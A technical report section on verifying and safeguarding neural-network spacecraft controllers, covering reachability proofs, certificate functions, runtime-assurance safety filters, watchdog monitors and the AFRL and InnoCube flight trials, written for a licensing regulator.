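| Four-rotor aircraft | 12 | 3 layers of 64 nodes | 5 seconds | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it; JuliaReach couldn't decide |

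In the docking problem, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts about 100 to 150 metres from its target. Its speed must stay below 20 centimetres per second, plus about 0.2 centimetres per second for each metre between it and the target. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this limit, but neither verifier with a reported result could prove it. The set of possible states that CORA calculates "explodes over time", according to Sasaki and colleagues. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which includes a version of this problem, uses a separate verdict when the over-approximation is too large to prove or disprove the property.

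Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit being nonlinear, since it depends on the spacecraft's total speed and its straight-line distance. The narrow margin probably also contributes. The fastest permitted starting speed is 39.6 centimetres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is 40.3, so even a slight over-approximation exceeds the limit. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, their verifier completed the proof in seven seconds.

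Even a full solution would cover only a small part of a docking. A spacecraft that obeyed the speed limit for 40 seconds would still be about 80 metres from its target. The hypothetical servicer's approach lasts 1,000 seconds, and the dangerous part comes at the end.

The attitude proof covers only one manoeuvre from nearly one starting point, because each of the six starting values varies by only 0.01. To cover every orientation and rotation rate the servicer might have, the company would need a huge number of such proofs or a different method.

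### Proofs that don't follow every step

Mandal and colleagues avoid following the spacecraft through time by using a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. Engineers train a second neural network to act as this function, and a verifier checks three conditions:

- The number is at most some value β in every permitted starting state.
- It is at least some larger value α in every unsafe state.
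- From any state where it is at most β, it falls by at least a fixed amount in the next control step, unless the spacecraft has already reached its goal.

Suppose β is 10, α is 12, and the number falls by at least 0.01 per step but can never go below zero. The number starts at 10 or less and only falls, so the spacecraft can't enter an unsafe state, where the number would be at least 12. The number can fall for at most 1,000 steps, so the spacecraft must reach its goal by then. The verifier only has to check one control step from each state, whereas the direct method needs a copy of the network for every step.

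Mandal and colleagues used this method to prove that a learned controller would bring a simulated spacecraft to its destination without breaking a speed rule. They kept both networks small so that the verifier could check them. To handle larger regions, they trained a sequence of certificates that the verifier could check together.

The company could support its claim about closing speed much more simply by showing that every control step that starts at or below 10 centimetres per second also ends at or below it. The speed would then stay within the limit for the whole approach. The verifier would need to consider every true distance together with every estimate within 5% of it. VNN-LIB 2.0, the 2026 version of the standard format for such properties, can express linear relations of this kind, unlike the previous version.

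Other researchers have proved that a spacecraft eventually makes progress even if it sometimes moves away from its target. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a search for a number of steps after which a docking spacecraft must be heading towards the goal. The researchers divided the possible states into regions and tried up to 20 steps for each. If every attempt on a region timed out, the search would take about 30 hours of computing and leave that region undecided.

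Engineers can also limit how much the network does. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional controller docks the spacecraft and a neural network only adds a correction. The analysis bounds how strongly thrust disturbances affect the motion. It uses the ARCH spacecraft with a new controller and doesn't prove the ARCH speed limit, so it doesn't solve the ARCH problem.

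### How far current methods reach

Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2026 that formal methods for neural networks remain limited to "small state spaces and short time horizons" and are therefore impractical for complex spacecraft control. The newest results mostly support their judgment about the size of the state space. A servicing spacecraft that moves and turns in three dimensions needs at least 12 states, not counting fuel or any movement of the client spacecraft. Verifiers have handled 12 states for a four-rotor aircraft, but only six of those states varied at the start, and the proof covered five seconds. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the 2026 verification verdicts were essentially the same as those of 2025, although some calculations became faster.

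The judgement about time horizons fits step-by-step reachability but not certificate functions, which have no fixed horizon. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) itself reports a proof that a learned controller would always dock eventually from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. The paper describes this proof as state of the art, but also as showing the method's limits, because the controller had few inputs and outputs and the dynamics were simple.

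A regulator therefore has little reason to demand a proof of the whole approach, but could reasonably ask for one about the controller's individual steps. The company should plan for this before training, since a controller that is too large or has too little margin may be impossible to verify afterwards. Proving the safety of a simple filter that overrides the network may also be easier.

### Questions to ask about a proof

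#### Does the property describe the hazard?

The company's claim about closing speed covers only the controller's commands, but a spacecraft's speed can change without a command. In the orbit used for the docking problem, a servicer moving away from the Earth at 10 centimetres per second gains about 2 centimetres per second along its orbit every 100 seconds with its thrusters off. The servicer might therefore exceed the speed limit even if the controller never commands an excessive speed. The company should instead prove that the speed itself stays within the limit at the end of each step.

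That version still doesn't rule out a collision, because a servicer could hit the client's solar panel at 9 centimetres per second without breaking the speed limit. To connect the proof to the hazard, the company also needs an argument about the direction of approach and the stopping distance.

#### What counts as a correct image?

The claim about the position estimator is much harder to prove. The controller's inputs are simple ranges of distances and speeds, but nobody can specify in pixels which images of the client are valid. If the input set includes every possible combination of pixels, the claim is meaningless, because most combinations show nothing.

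Researchers use several substitutes, most commonly a single image in which every pixel may change slightly. In an example from Ladner and colleagues, a network trained to make proofs easier labels 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, a verifier proved that the label stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels labels only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved that the label stays correct under those changes for 35.5% of all the photographs. A shadow moving across the client would change many pixels by far more than 8 levels.

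Another approach defines the input set by the physical cause of the change. In the MetaRoom problems, the set covers the images a camera would record as it moves or turns slightly indoors. The movements are tiny, with a radius of 0.01 millimetres in one example. If each proof covered a stretch of 0.02 millimetres, the company would need 5 million proofs for the 100-metre approach, even if the lighting and viewing angle stayed constant.

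A third substitute is a generator, a neural network that produces images from a few numbers. One set of competition tasks uses a generator with five inputs: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scene. A verifier checks whether a second network recovers roughly the right distance from each generated image. The best verifiers solved 20 of the 21 tasks and found counterexamples in 12.

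This method is the closest match to the servicer's estimator, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce glare from crumpled foil, the proof doesn't cover that glare. The company would have to use real photographs to show that the generator is representative, which raises the same statistical problems as testing. A regulator should be suspicious of a claimed proof that the estimator is "never wrong by more than 5%" until the company explains which images the proof covers.

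#### Does the flight computer do the same arithmetic?

Many verifiers produce proofs that hold for exact real numbers, but a flight computer rounds every result, so a property proved by a narrow margin may fail on the spacecraft. The competition organisers have the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. They fix the software version used to run each network, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that numerical details could still change a borderline result.

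The company can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. If it proves a limit of 9.9 centimetres per second and shows that rounding can't change the speed by more than 0.1, the limit of 10 still holds. One of the competing verifiers, PyRAT, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. In either case, the proof should cover the converted network that will fly.

#### Is the model of the spacecraft right?

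A closed-loop proof depends on equations for how the spacecraft moves. The docking problem uses a first-order approximation of orbital motion, a fixed mass and thrusters that deliver exactly the commanded force. A real servicer gets lighter as it burns fuel, and the force from its thrusters varies. Engineers can represent these variations as ranges in the equations, but wider ranges make the over-approximation grow faster.

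Whether a controller passes verification can depend on the timing assumed in the proof. Most ARCH participants assume that the network issues a command at regular intervals and holds it until the next one, but the verifier immrax treats the network as responding continuously. On a pendulum-balancing problem, the three other verifiers proved that the controller works, while immrax found that it fails under continuous control. The company should therefore show that the timing in its proof matches the flight computer, including the longest delay the company expects for an image.

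#### Has the network changed?

A retrained controller needs a new proof as well as new tests, although the company can rerun the verifier automatically and may have an answer within minutes. This is an advantage over a flight record, which takes time to rebuild. But the new network may be harder to verify than the old one, even if it performs better.

The latest version of the verifier NNV can analyse networks whose weights vary within limits. But radiation can flip a bit and change a weight by more than any such limit, so the company still needs the hash check before the approach.

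### What a regulator can check cheaply

A licensing body can start by reviewing the specification, which is often only a page or two long, and doesn't need to repeat the whole proof. A reviewer should check that the input ranges match the operating domain and use the units the network expects. If the network takes distances as fractions of 100 metres and the specification gives them in metres, the proof covers inputs that will never occur in flight. Checking whether the network inputs from a few ordinary approach trajectories fall within the specified ranges would expose this mistake.

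The verifier's own record comes next, and it should identify the network by its hash, give the verifier's version and settings, and list every region of the operating domain with its result. A summary can easily omit regions marked "unknown" or the fact that the input set was reduced. CORA, for example, completed a proof for a problem about balancing a pole on a cart only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its original width.

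A reviewer should also check what kind of guarantee a verifier provides when it reports a property as "proved". SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, can report that a property holds after sampling the network and searching for its extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are closer to test results than proofs. NNV and its successor n2v offer both exact methods and methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

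Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Written summaries can be wrong too. The results table in the ARCH report lists immrax as disproving the attitude-control property, but the text describes a successful proof. The company could reduce the risk of verifier errors by using two verifiers with different methods and testing both on problems with known answers, such as those the competition now includes.

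The best safeguard is a proof certificate, a file that records why no counterexample exists so that a separate program can check it. For the toy network, the certificate could consist of the two sloping lines. The checker would confirm that *a* never rises above its line, that *b* never falls below its own, and that the difference is 2.25. This check wouldn't depend on how the verifier found the lines. If a proof splits the problem into cases, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the entire input set.

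A certificate would let a regulator accept results from a verifier it has no reason to trust, because a separate program can check the certificate. This checker can be much shorter than the verifier, and engineers can assure it with conventional methods. Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up in 2026, is an extreme example of such a verifier, because its developers produced the code in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It has no incorrect results in the competition's table, but few regulators would want to base a licence on that alone.

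Certificates aren't yet standard. Ladner and colleagues cite research on producing them but describe requiring them from all competitors as a longer-term goal. A certificate can also become very large if the proof needs many cases. Until more verifiers can produce certificates, a regulator could request one where available and otherwise ask for agreement between two independent verifiers.

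## Runtime monitors and safety filters

Current verifiers can't prove that the whole approach is safe, but the company may not need to prove much about its guidance controller. It can put a small guard program between the controller and the thrusters. The guard checks each command against a few safety rules and corrects or replaces any command that would break them. With this method, called runtime assurance, engineers only have to prove that the guard keeps the servicer within the rules, whatever command arrives.

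The guard can be far simpler than the network because it doesn't have to perform the docking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically lagged the controllers by years or decades. With a guard, an operator doesn't have to wait for those methods. The proof still holds after the network is retrained because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. If the guard is independent and has time to act, the controller may fall into the FAA's semi-autonomous category instead of the autonomous one.

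### Switching, filtering and prediction

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the classic switching design. An advanced controller normally flies the spacecraft while a simpler, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller if the advanced controller's next command would take the spacecraft out of a safe region. A rocket's autonomous flight safety system is similar, except that its backup action is to end the flight.

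A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. If the network commands a hard push towards the client, the filter might pass on a weaker push. This is smoother than switching, and one filter can enforce several rules at once. However, the flight computer has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

In their 2026 testing framework, Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish recovery guards from reversionary guards. A recovery guard prevents a particular violation, such as a collision, but can't complete the mission. A reversionary guard hands over to another controller that can, such as a rule-based docking program. The servicer's backup only backs away, so it is a recovery guard, which is enough for a licensing body concerned with third parties.

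The guard also needs a way to decide what is safe. An explicit monitor evaluates a formula, such as a speed limit. A predictive, or implicit, monitor simulates what the backup would do after the proposed command and accepts the command only if the backup could still keep the spacecraft within the rules. Prediction is useful when nobody can write the safe region as a formula, but it covers only the simulated period.

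Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tried all four combinations on a simulated docking spacecraft.

| Guard | How it judges safety | How it intervenes | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Formula | Replaces the command | 1 |
| Explicit filtering | Formula | Adjusts the command | 3.25 |
| Predictive switching | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Replaces the command | 11.3 |
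| Predictive filtering | Simulated backup manoeuvre | Adjusts the command | 13.3 |

All four guards kept the spacecraft within its speed limits, although the main controller ignored those limits. The predictive guards looked only five seconds ahead, in which time a servicer moving at 10 centimetres per second travels half a metre. The predictive switching guard also "chattered", switching rapidly between the two controllers. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so the backup stays in control until a stated condition is met. For the servicer, the condition could be a command from the ground after engineers have examined the data.

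The choice of guard also depends on which commands it has access to. Some networks output only waypoints, which other software turns into thruster firings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a guard at the waypoint level can't directly limit torque or velocity and tends to intervene unnecessarily. The servicer's network commands the thrusters directly, so the company can use a filter.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

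A speed limit like the one in the ARCH docking problem shows how a filter works:

*v*_max = *v*₀ + *v*₁*r*,

where *r* is the distance to the client in metres. Dunlap and colleagues set *v*₀ to 0.2 metres per second and *v*₁ to 0.0041 per second, which is four times the rate at which their spacecraft circles the Earth in radians per second. The limit is therefore 61 centimetres per second at 100 metres and 24 at 10 metres.

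The filter calculates a safety margin, *h* = *v*_max − *v*, where *v* is the actual speed. A negative margin means that the spacecraft is too fast. The barrier condition limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

If the designer sets the rate *α* to 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. This limit is the core of the safety proof, and it doesn't depend on how the network chose its command.

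To apply the condition, the filter needs to know what changes the margin. On a straight approach, ignoring orbital drift, the limit falls by *v*₁*v* each second because the spacecraft is getting closer. Any forward acceleration *a* reduces the margin further. The condition therefore becomes

*a* ≤ *αh* − *v*₁*v*.

Suppose the spacecraft is 100 metres away and closing at 55 centimetres per second, and the network commands full forward thrust. In the published example, full thrust is 1 newton, which accelerates the 12-kilogram spacecraft at 8.3 centimetres per second squared.

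1. The margin is 6.1 centimetres per second, so it may shrink by 0.61 centimetres per second each second.
2. The falling limit already accounts for 0.23 of that.
3. The remaining 0.38 is the greatest acceleration the filter can allow.
4. The filter therefore cuts the thrust from 1 newton to about 0.046.

If the network had commanded 0.03 newtons, the filter would have passed the command on unchanged. At 10 metres and 24 centimetres per second, the margin is so small that the spacecraft has to slow down, so the filter would replace the same forward push with about 0.01 newtons of braking.

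A real filter does this in three dimensions and for several rules at once. It solves for the command *u* closest to the network's command *u*_des, minimising |*u* − *u*_des|² subject to a barrier condition for every rule.

The proof doesn't show that the speed limit is a good one. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) uses the same formula with half the slope, which gives a limit of 41 centimetres per second at 100 metres. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) uses a steeper slope, which gives 97 centimetres per second at the same distance. A filter can enforce any of these limits, but none is strict enough for the company's claim of 10 centimetres per second. To validate its choice of limit, the company would have to justify it from its own spacecraft's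 stopping distance and the damage a collision would do.

### The STARS filter

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed a much larger filter in its three-year programme Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). Hobbs and colleagues report that the filter enforces 14 constraints at once. They list 11 kinds, some with a separate limit for each axis. The spacecraft must keep clear of others, slow down near its target, stay in the area and avoid a collision if it loses thrust. The remaining constraints limit its speed and rotation, keep its sensors from pointing at the Sun, point its antenna at the ground, and keep temperature, battery charge and fuel within limits.

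One filter can enforce most of these constraints as barrier conditions, but the fuel limit needs a separate switch, because a filter that saved fuel by limiting thrust might leave the spacecraft unable to brake. The 2023 design by Dunlap and colleagues switches to a backup controller before the spacecraft reaches its fuel limit. The backup steers it into an elliptical path around its target, where it can stay without using fuel.

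#### When the rules conflict

With this many rules, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Dunlap and colleagues tested the rules on position and speed with five spacecraft inspecting a sixth, in 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each. One central filter for all five never failed. When each spacecraft had its own filter, at least one failed in 9.05% of the simulations. Every failure involved the rule against pointing a sensor at the Sun while looking at another inspector. Each filter assumed that its spacecraft could use its full acceleration to obey this rule, but the other rules sometimes prevented that. Without the Sun rule, the separate filters also passed every simulation. A licensing body should look for similar conflicts when two operators fly filtered spacecraft near each other.

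McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, tested the rules on spacecraft orientation. Of 5,000 simulations, 84 failed, a pass rate of 98.32%. In 43 of the failures a sensor pointed too close to the Sun, and in 32 the battery ran too low. More than half of the failed simulations broke at least two rules. Violations of the communication rule didn't count as failures because the designers deliberately made that rule flexible.

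They did this with a slack variable, a number that lets the filter break a rule by some amount but adds a large penalty to the optimisation when it does. The filter then breaks the rule only when it can't find a command that satisfies every rule. This is a sensible way to put collision avoidance ahead of a radio link, but it lets an operator claim to "enforce" a rule that the filter may break. The licence application should state which rules have slack and in what order the filter relaxes them.

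The simulation by McQuinn and colleagues also passes the original command through if the solver finds no answer. The 5,000 runs had no main controller, so this default never let a dangerous command through. The 2,000 runs with five spacecraft had none either. Both campaigns therefore tested whether the filters could handle many starting points, but not whether they could restrain a neural network that issued unsafe commands from those points. The researchers tested aggressive controllers only in individual simulations. For the servicer, a solver failure should trigger the backup instead.

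#### Settings, timing and training

In the STARS prototype, human supervisors can change the limits during a mission, reorder their priorities or turn them off. This is useful for an experiment, but a licence should specify which settings the operator may change without permission, because a safety proof does not cover a rule that somebody has turned off.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the networks and most of the filter configurations ran in well under 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, fast enough for ten updates a second. The filter took less time when the network's commands were already safe, so the company should time its filter on unsafe commands.

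The programme also found that networks trained behind a filter can come to depend on it, unless the training penalises them for triggering it. Such a network may fly well in tests with the filter on and still send frequent dangerous commands. If the company argues that a collision requires both the controller and the filter to fail, it should test the controller with the filter off to measure how often the controller fails.

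### Watchdogs

A filter checks commands against fixed rules, so it gives no warning that the network's performance is about to fall. A watchdog is a monitor designed to give that warning, and it may also detect inputs unlike those the network was tested on.

The 2026 framework by Hobbs and colleagues includes a watchdog called BetterNet. To build it, engineers run the network it monitors through simulated missions and record the values at the network's inner nodes and a measure of its performance. They fit a statistical model that predicts performance from those inner values. In flight, the model estimates the probability that the network will meet its requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which is high when the inner values are unlike those in the fitting data and the prediction is therefore less reliable.

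Hobbs and colleagues fitted BetterNet to an attitude controller and later compared its predictions with data from orbit. Some of them had previously worked on similar technology for networks that estimate a satellite's position and orientation from images, which is the harder problem for the servicer.

A regulator needs to know how often a watchdog raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real problem. Hobbs and colleagues report neither rate for BetterNet, and a single flight couldn't establish them. These rates matter because even a watchdog that seems accurate can be impractical. Suppose one catches 90% of the estimator's bad answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. Over an approach with 10,000 images and one bad estimate, the company should expect about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones. If every alarm aborted the approach, the servicer would almost never dock.

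The company could filter out isolated false alarms by requiring ten alarms in a row, which is one second at ten images per second. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, so false alarms probably come in runs, and the rule would also miss short bursts of real errors. The company should therefore measure both rates per approach, using the final alarm rule.

The miss rate is harder to measure because doing so requires examples of failure. If the watchdog catches all of 59 independent failures, the company can be 95% confident that the watchdog misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind. Stress testing can supply the examples, but failures that a search program finds in simulation may differ from those in orbit. A watchdog fitted to simulated data can also reproduce the simulator's errors. If an unfamiliar shadow produces ordinary values inside the network, both the performance estimate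 and the outlier score may look normal.

A watchdog therefore seems best suited to early responses that cause little disruption, such as holding position at 50 metres while ground controllers review the images. The safety claim can then depend on the filter and the backup, so a missed warning doesn't by itself remove the protection.

### What the guard depends on

There is a strong case for runtime assurance because it replaces an intractable question about a network with several ordinary engineering questions. But those questions still need answers, and a proof about the filter relies on assumed answers to many of them.

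#### A true distance and speed

The filter's safety proof applies to the spacecraft's true distance and speed, but the filter has only measurements of them. McQuinn and colleagues used exact measurements in their simulations and left sensor uncertainty to future work.

If the filter takes its measurements from the learned position estimator, one fault can make both the controller and the filter fail. Suppose the camera freezes when the 12-kilogram spacecraft is 30 metres from the client and closing at 10 centimetres per second. The reported distance stays at 30 metres, so the filter, which works out speed from successive distances, calculates a speed of zero. It then calculates a margin of 32 centimetres per second and permits an acceleration of 3.2 centimetres per second squared. The controller receives the same frozen distance and may keep commanding forward thrust. If it accelerates at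 the permitted limit, the spacecraft would hit the client 40 seconds later at about 1.4 metres per second, while the filter still calculated a margin of 32 centimetres per second.

A frozen image is easy to detect, but subtler errors can have the same effect. The company's first safety claim is that the estimator's position error stays within 5%, which is half a metre either way at a distance of 10 metres. If the error drifts from 5% too low to 5% too high over ten seconds, it adds a metre to the reported distance, enough to hide a real closing speed of 10 centimetres per second. The position claim can therefore be true while the filter's speed estimate is badly wrong, so the company needs a separate claim about speed.

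The usual solution is to give the safety filter its own sensor, such as the laser rangefinder suggested earlier. The filter can use whichever reading is more cautious and trigger the backup if the two differ by too much. This works well as long as the sensors don't share a weakness. A laser beam may pass through a gap in the client's structure or hit the body behind a protruding panel, and both sensors might depend on the same clock or power supply.

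The company can also add a margin for error. If the measured speed may be wrong by 2 centimetres per second, the filter can enforce a limit 2 centimetres per second lower. *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) applies the same idea to disturbances in the motion, using a filter that stays safe under any disturbance up to a stated size. Because the filter assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, the spacecraft can use only part of the region that is actually safe. A generous margin for measurement error may likewise make docking slow or impossible.

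Physical tests provide some evidence that filters tolerate imperfect conditions. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used a learned network and a filter to control drones that imitated spacecraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the drones stayed on task and within their constraints despite disturbances. But the laboratory tracks its drones with a motion-capture system, so the result provides little evidence about a filter that relies on a learned camera system.

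#### Enough thrust, fuel and time

A safety filter can only choose among commands that the thrusters can carry out. Dunlap and colleagues derived the minimum thrust needed to obey their speed limit and concluded that 1 newton was enough out to 10 kilometres. But their formula compares a force with an acceleration without dividing the force by the spacecraft's mass. With that corrected, 1 newton meets the condition only out to about 2.9 kilometres. The filter may still work further away, because the condition covers a worst case. Within 100 metres, the thrusters have about 20 times the force they need. A reviewer can find this kind of error by checking the units.

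Published values also don't apply to a heavier spacecraft. At 24 centimetres per second, the 12-kilogram spacecraft can stop in about 35 centimetres, but a 1,200-kilogram servicer with the same thrusters would need 35 metres. Even at 10 centimetres per second, the servicer would need 6 metres.

Faults reduce the available thrust further. If a forward thruster sticks open at full power, an equally strong opposing thruster can only cancel it, so the servicer can't slow down. The backup would need to close a separate valve or have a stronger way to brake. The backup also needs fuel that the network isn't allowed to use, which is another reason for the fuel switch.

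A barrier condition may hold when the filter checks it but fail before the next check. At ten updates a second, full thrust can change the small spacecraft's speed by 0.8 centimetres per second between updates. Hobbs and colleagues found that designers can use a discrete version of the barrier condition if a filter has to run slowly. The company's proof should use the filter's real update rate and include the longest delay expected from the sensors and thrusters.

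#### Somewhere safe to go

A satellite with a fault usually enters safe mode. It turns its solar panels to the Sun, contacts the ground and waits. This is reasonable when nothing is nearby, but a servicer that stops controlling its motion 20 metres from its client while closing at 10 centimetres per second will hit the client in a little over three minutes.

One solution is to fly only passively safe trajectories, on which the servicer would miss the client even if its thrusters stopped working. Dunlap and colleagues make this a rule in their filter. At each step, the filter calculates where the servicer would drift without thrust and requires that path to stay clear of the client for 500 seconds, which gives operators about eight minutes to respond. But the orbit takes 102 minutes, and the servicer could still hit the client after the first eight. If recovering a disabled servicer could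 take a day, the company should check the drift for at least that long.

Passive safety can't cover the last part of a docking, because the servicer has to be on course to touch the client. If it flew straight in at 10 centimetres per second, with negligible orbital drift, it would break the 500-second rule 50 metres out. To keep obeying the rule, it would have to slow down in proportion to the remaining distance, and it would never arrive. The company could keep the servicer on passively safe paths until it had checked all the equipment at a holding point, then make the final approach as short as possible. The final approach depends on active braking, so the company has to show that the braking system still works after any single fault.

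#### A complete list of hazards

A filter enforces only the rules its designers thought of. The STARS team rightly derived its constraints from a hazard analysis, but its list has no rule about thruster exhaust striking the client spacecraft. To brake during an approach, the servicer has to fire its thrusters towards the client. The exhaust could damage the client's solar panels or set it tumbling, so the filter's own intervention may create a hazard.

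Rules can also be wrong for a new task. Dunlap and colleagues' 2024 inspection study represents the two spacecraft as spheres with radii of 5 and 10 metres and forbids the spheres to touch. That suits an inspection, but it would keep the servicer's centre at least 15 metres from the client's and so might make refuelling impossible. The company would have to replace the sphere with a narrow corridor leading to the docking point, and make a new argument that the corridor avoids the client's antennas and panels and that the client will hold still.

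Conservative margins help with known hazards of uncertain size, but not with hazards the filter has no rule for. To find missing rules, the licensing body can compare the filter with the company's fault tree and ask which rule or other protection blocks each path to a collision. People from outside the design team should also look for paths that the tree omits.

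## Flight trials of learned controllers

Simulations, laboratory rigs and safety proofs all rely on a model of the spacecraft. In a flight trial, engineers run the learned component on a real spacecraft and find out where that model is wrong. Most teams have started with attitude control, which turns a satellite without changing its path. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, the controller then has to learn three directions of motion instead of six, and the risks are easier to manage. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or radio contact, but it won't drift into another satellite.

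### The US Air Force trial

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the STARS filter, has since put a learned controller in orbit. In July, AFRL (2026) announced that it had sent a neural network by radio to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre cubes, in this case six. The network had to keep a sensor pointing within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It issued waypoints (directions for the satellite to face), and the satellite's conventional attitude control system carried out the turns.

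Hobbs and colleagues had put this attitude controller through thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests, the last with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. The processor tests had led them to correct the waypoint calculation and send waypoints less often, so that the satellite could settle between turns.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor on target until the Sun came too close, then turned the sensor away, always keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. From about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target, which broke the pointing requirement. This may have been unavoidable, because when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target, no direction is both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Turning away was correct in either case, because protecting the sensor matters more than staying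 on target.

The BetterNet watchdog gave early warning of this. Its predicted chance of success began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the network missed its requirement. Its outlier score stayed low, which suggests that the flight resembled the simulations behind the watchdog. This is encouraging, but it is only one event, and it was easy to predict because engineers can calculate the Sun's position long in advance. A short conventional program could have given the same warning. A watchdog would be more useful if it could predict problems that engineers can't calculate in advance, such as a failing wheel.

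#### What the guards did

Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that the watchdog and the safety filters ran in "shadow mode", recording how they would have acted without taking control. AFRL's announcement confirms this. The network therefore kept the sensor away from the Sun without a filter correcting its commands. This gives a regulator clearer evidence about the network than a flight with an active filter would have. But it doesn't show that the filter can enforce the limit when a network's commands would violate it, and Hobbs and colleagues left the filter's results to a later paper.

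#### How much the trial supports

The ground tests matched the flight well, with the satellite's orientation typically differing by less than 5 degrees. The differences were largest while the satellite settled after big turns. A 5-degree error matters little if the network keeps the sensor well clear of the limit, but a sensor that stays 48 degrees from the Sun in simulation could come within 43 degrees in flight, which would break the limit.

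The comparison is also weaker evidence than a prediction, because the team produced it after the flight using the satellite's true starting conditions. This is a fair way to test a simulator, and Hobbs and colleagues explain that nobody can know the exact starting state days or weeks ahead. But a regulator can't learn from the comparison how well the team could have predicted the flight.

Hobbs and colleagues show results from one run. By the same calculation as for the simulated approaches, a single success only supports a claim that the failure rate is below 95%. As in the hardware tests, the team reports no injected faults, so the trial covers only a healthy satellite. Because the network only turned the satellite, the trial provides no direct evidence about steering one spacecraft towards another.

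### Würzburg's attitude controller

A team at the University of Würzburg had already flown a learned controller in 2025, on a 4.2-kilogram CubeSat called InnoCube. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that directly commanded the satellite's reaction wheels once a second. These are motor-driven wheels inside the satellite, and when one speeds up, the satellite turns the other way.

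On 30 October 2025 the network turned InnoCube, which settled within 1 degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds. The operators had tightened the safety limits since launch, so the team retrained the network to respect the new limits and flew the new version in December. All 15 manoeuvres the team reports for this version settled within 1 degree. If those were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 18%.

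The team trained the network entirely in simulation. To help it transfer to the real satellite, they changed the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% from run to run, added sensor noise, and varied how well the satellite cancelled its own magnetism. A network that works across the whole range of simulated conditions has a good chance of working on the real satellite, if the real satellite falls within that range.

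InnoCube's wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. Wheels also stopped responding near zero speed, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute when the wheel's actual speed had not. The network still reached its targets. These unplanned faults in effect provided the fault injection that the AFRL trial lacked.

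The faults slowed the controller down. On 17 December it made the same turn six times in a row, and the team later simulated those turns.

| Repeat of the same turn | Time to settle in orbit (seconds) | Time to settle in simulation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 38 |
| 2 | 66 | 38 |
| 3 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | 96 | 38 |
| 5 | 74 | 38 |
| 6 | 44 | 36 |

The slowest turn took more than twice as long as the fastest, although the network's weights never changed. This non-determinism comes from the spacecraft as a whole, not from the network. The simulator predicted the final pointing accuracy well, but its estimate of the time needed to reach it was off by 32 seconds on average. That hardly matters for a satellite looking at the stars. But if the servicer were closing at 10 centimetres per second and took 32 seconds longer than expected to correct a sideways error, it would finish about three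 metres nearer the client than expected.

#### Measuring the result independently

The team measured pointing accuracy with the same gyroscopes that guided the controller. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is turning, and the computer adds up these rates over time to work out where the satellite is pointing. Small errors accumulate, so the satellite could drift off target while its own data showed it on target. This was acceptable for an experiment about control alone, but a regulator assessing the servicer should ask for measurements from a sensor that neither network uses, such as the laser rangefinder.

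Djebko and colleagues also flew InnoCube's ordinary controller through the same two lists of turns. It settled within 1 degree in five of 13 cases, while the network did so in all 13. They present this as a reference rather than a contest, because the ordinary controller only had to meet much looser pointing requirements and nobody had tuned it for accuracy. An applicant would be misusing the figures by citing them as proof that learned controllers are better.

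#### A safety cage that never acted

InnoCube carried a safety cage of the kind that ECSS recommends. It was designed to switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis. The operators also limited each experiment to 15 minutes. The cage never intervened, which counts in the network's favor but means the flights provide no evidence that the cage would have worked.

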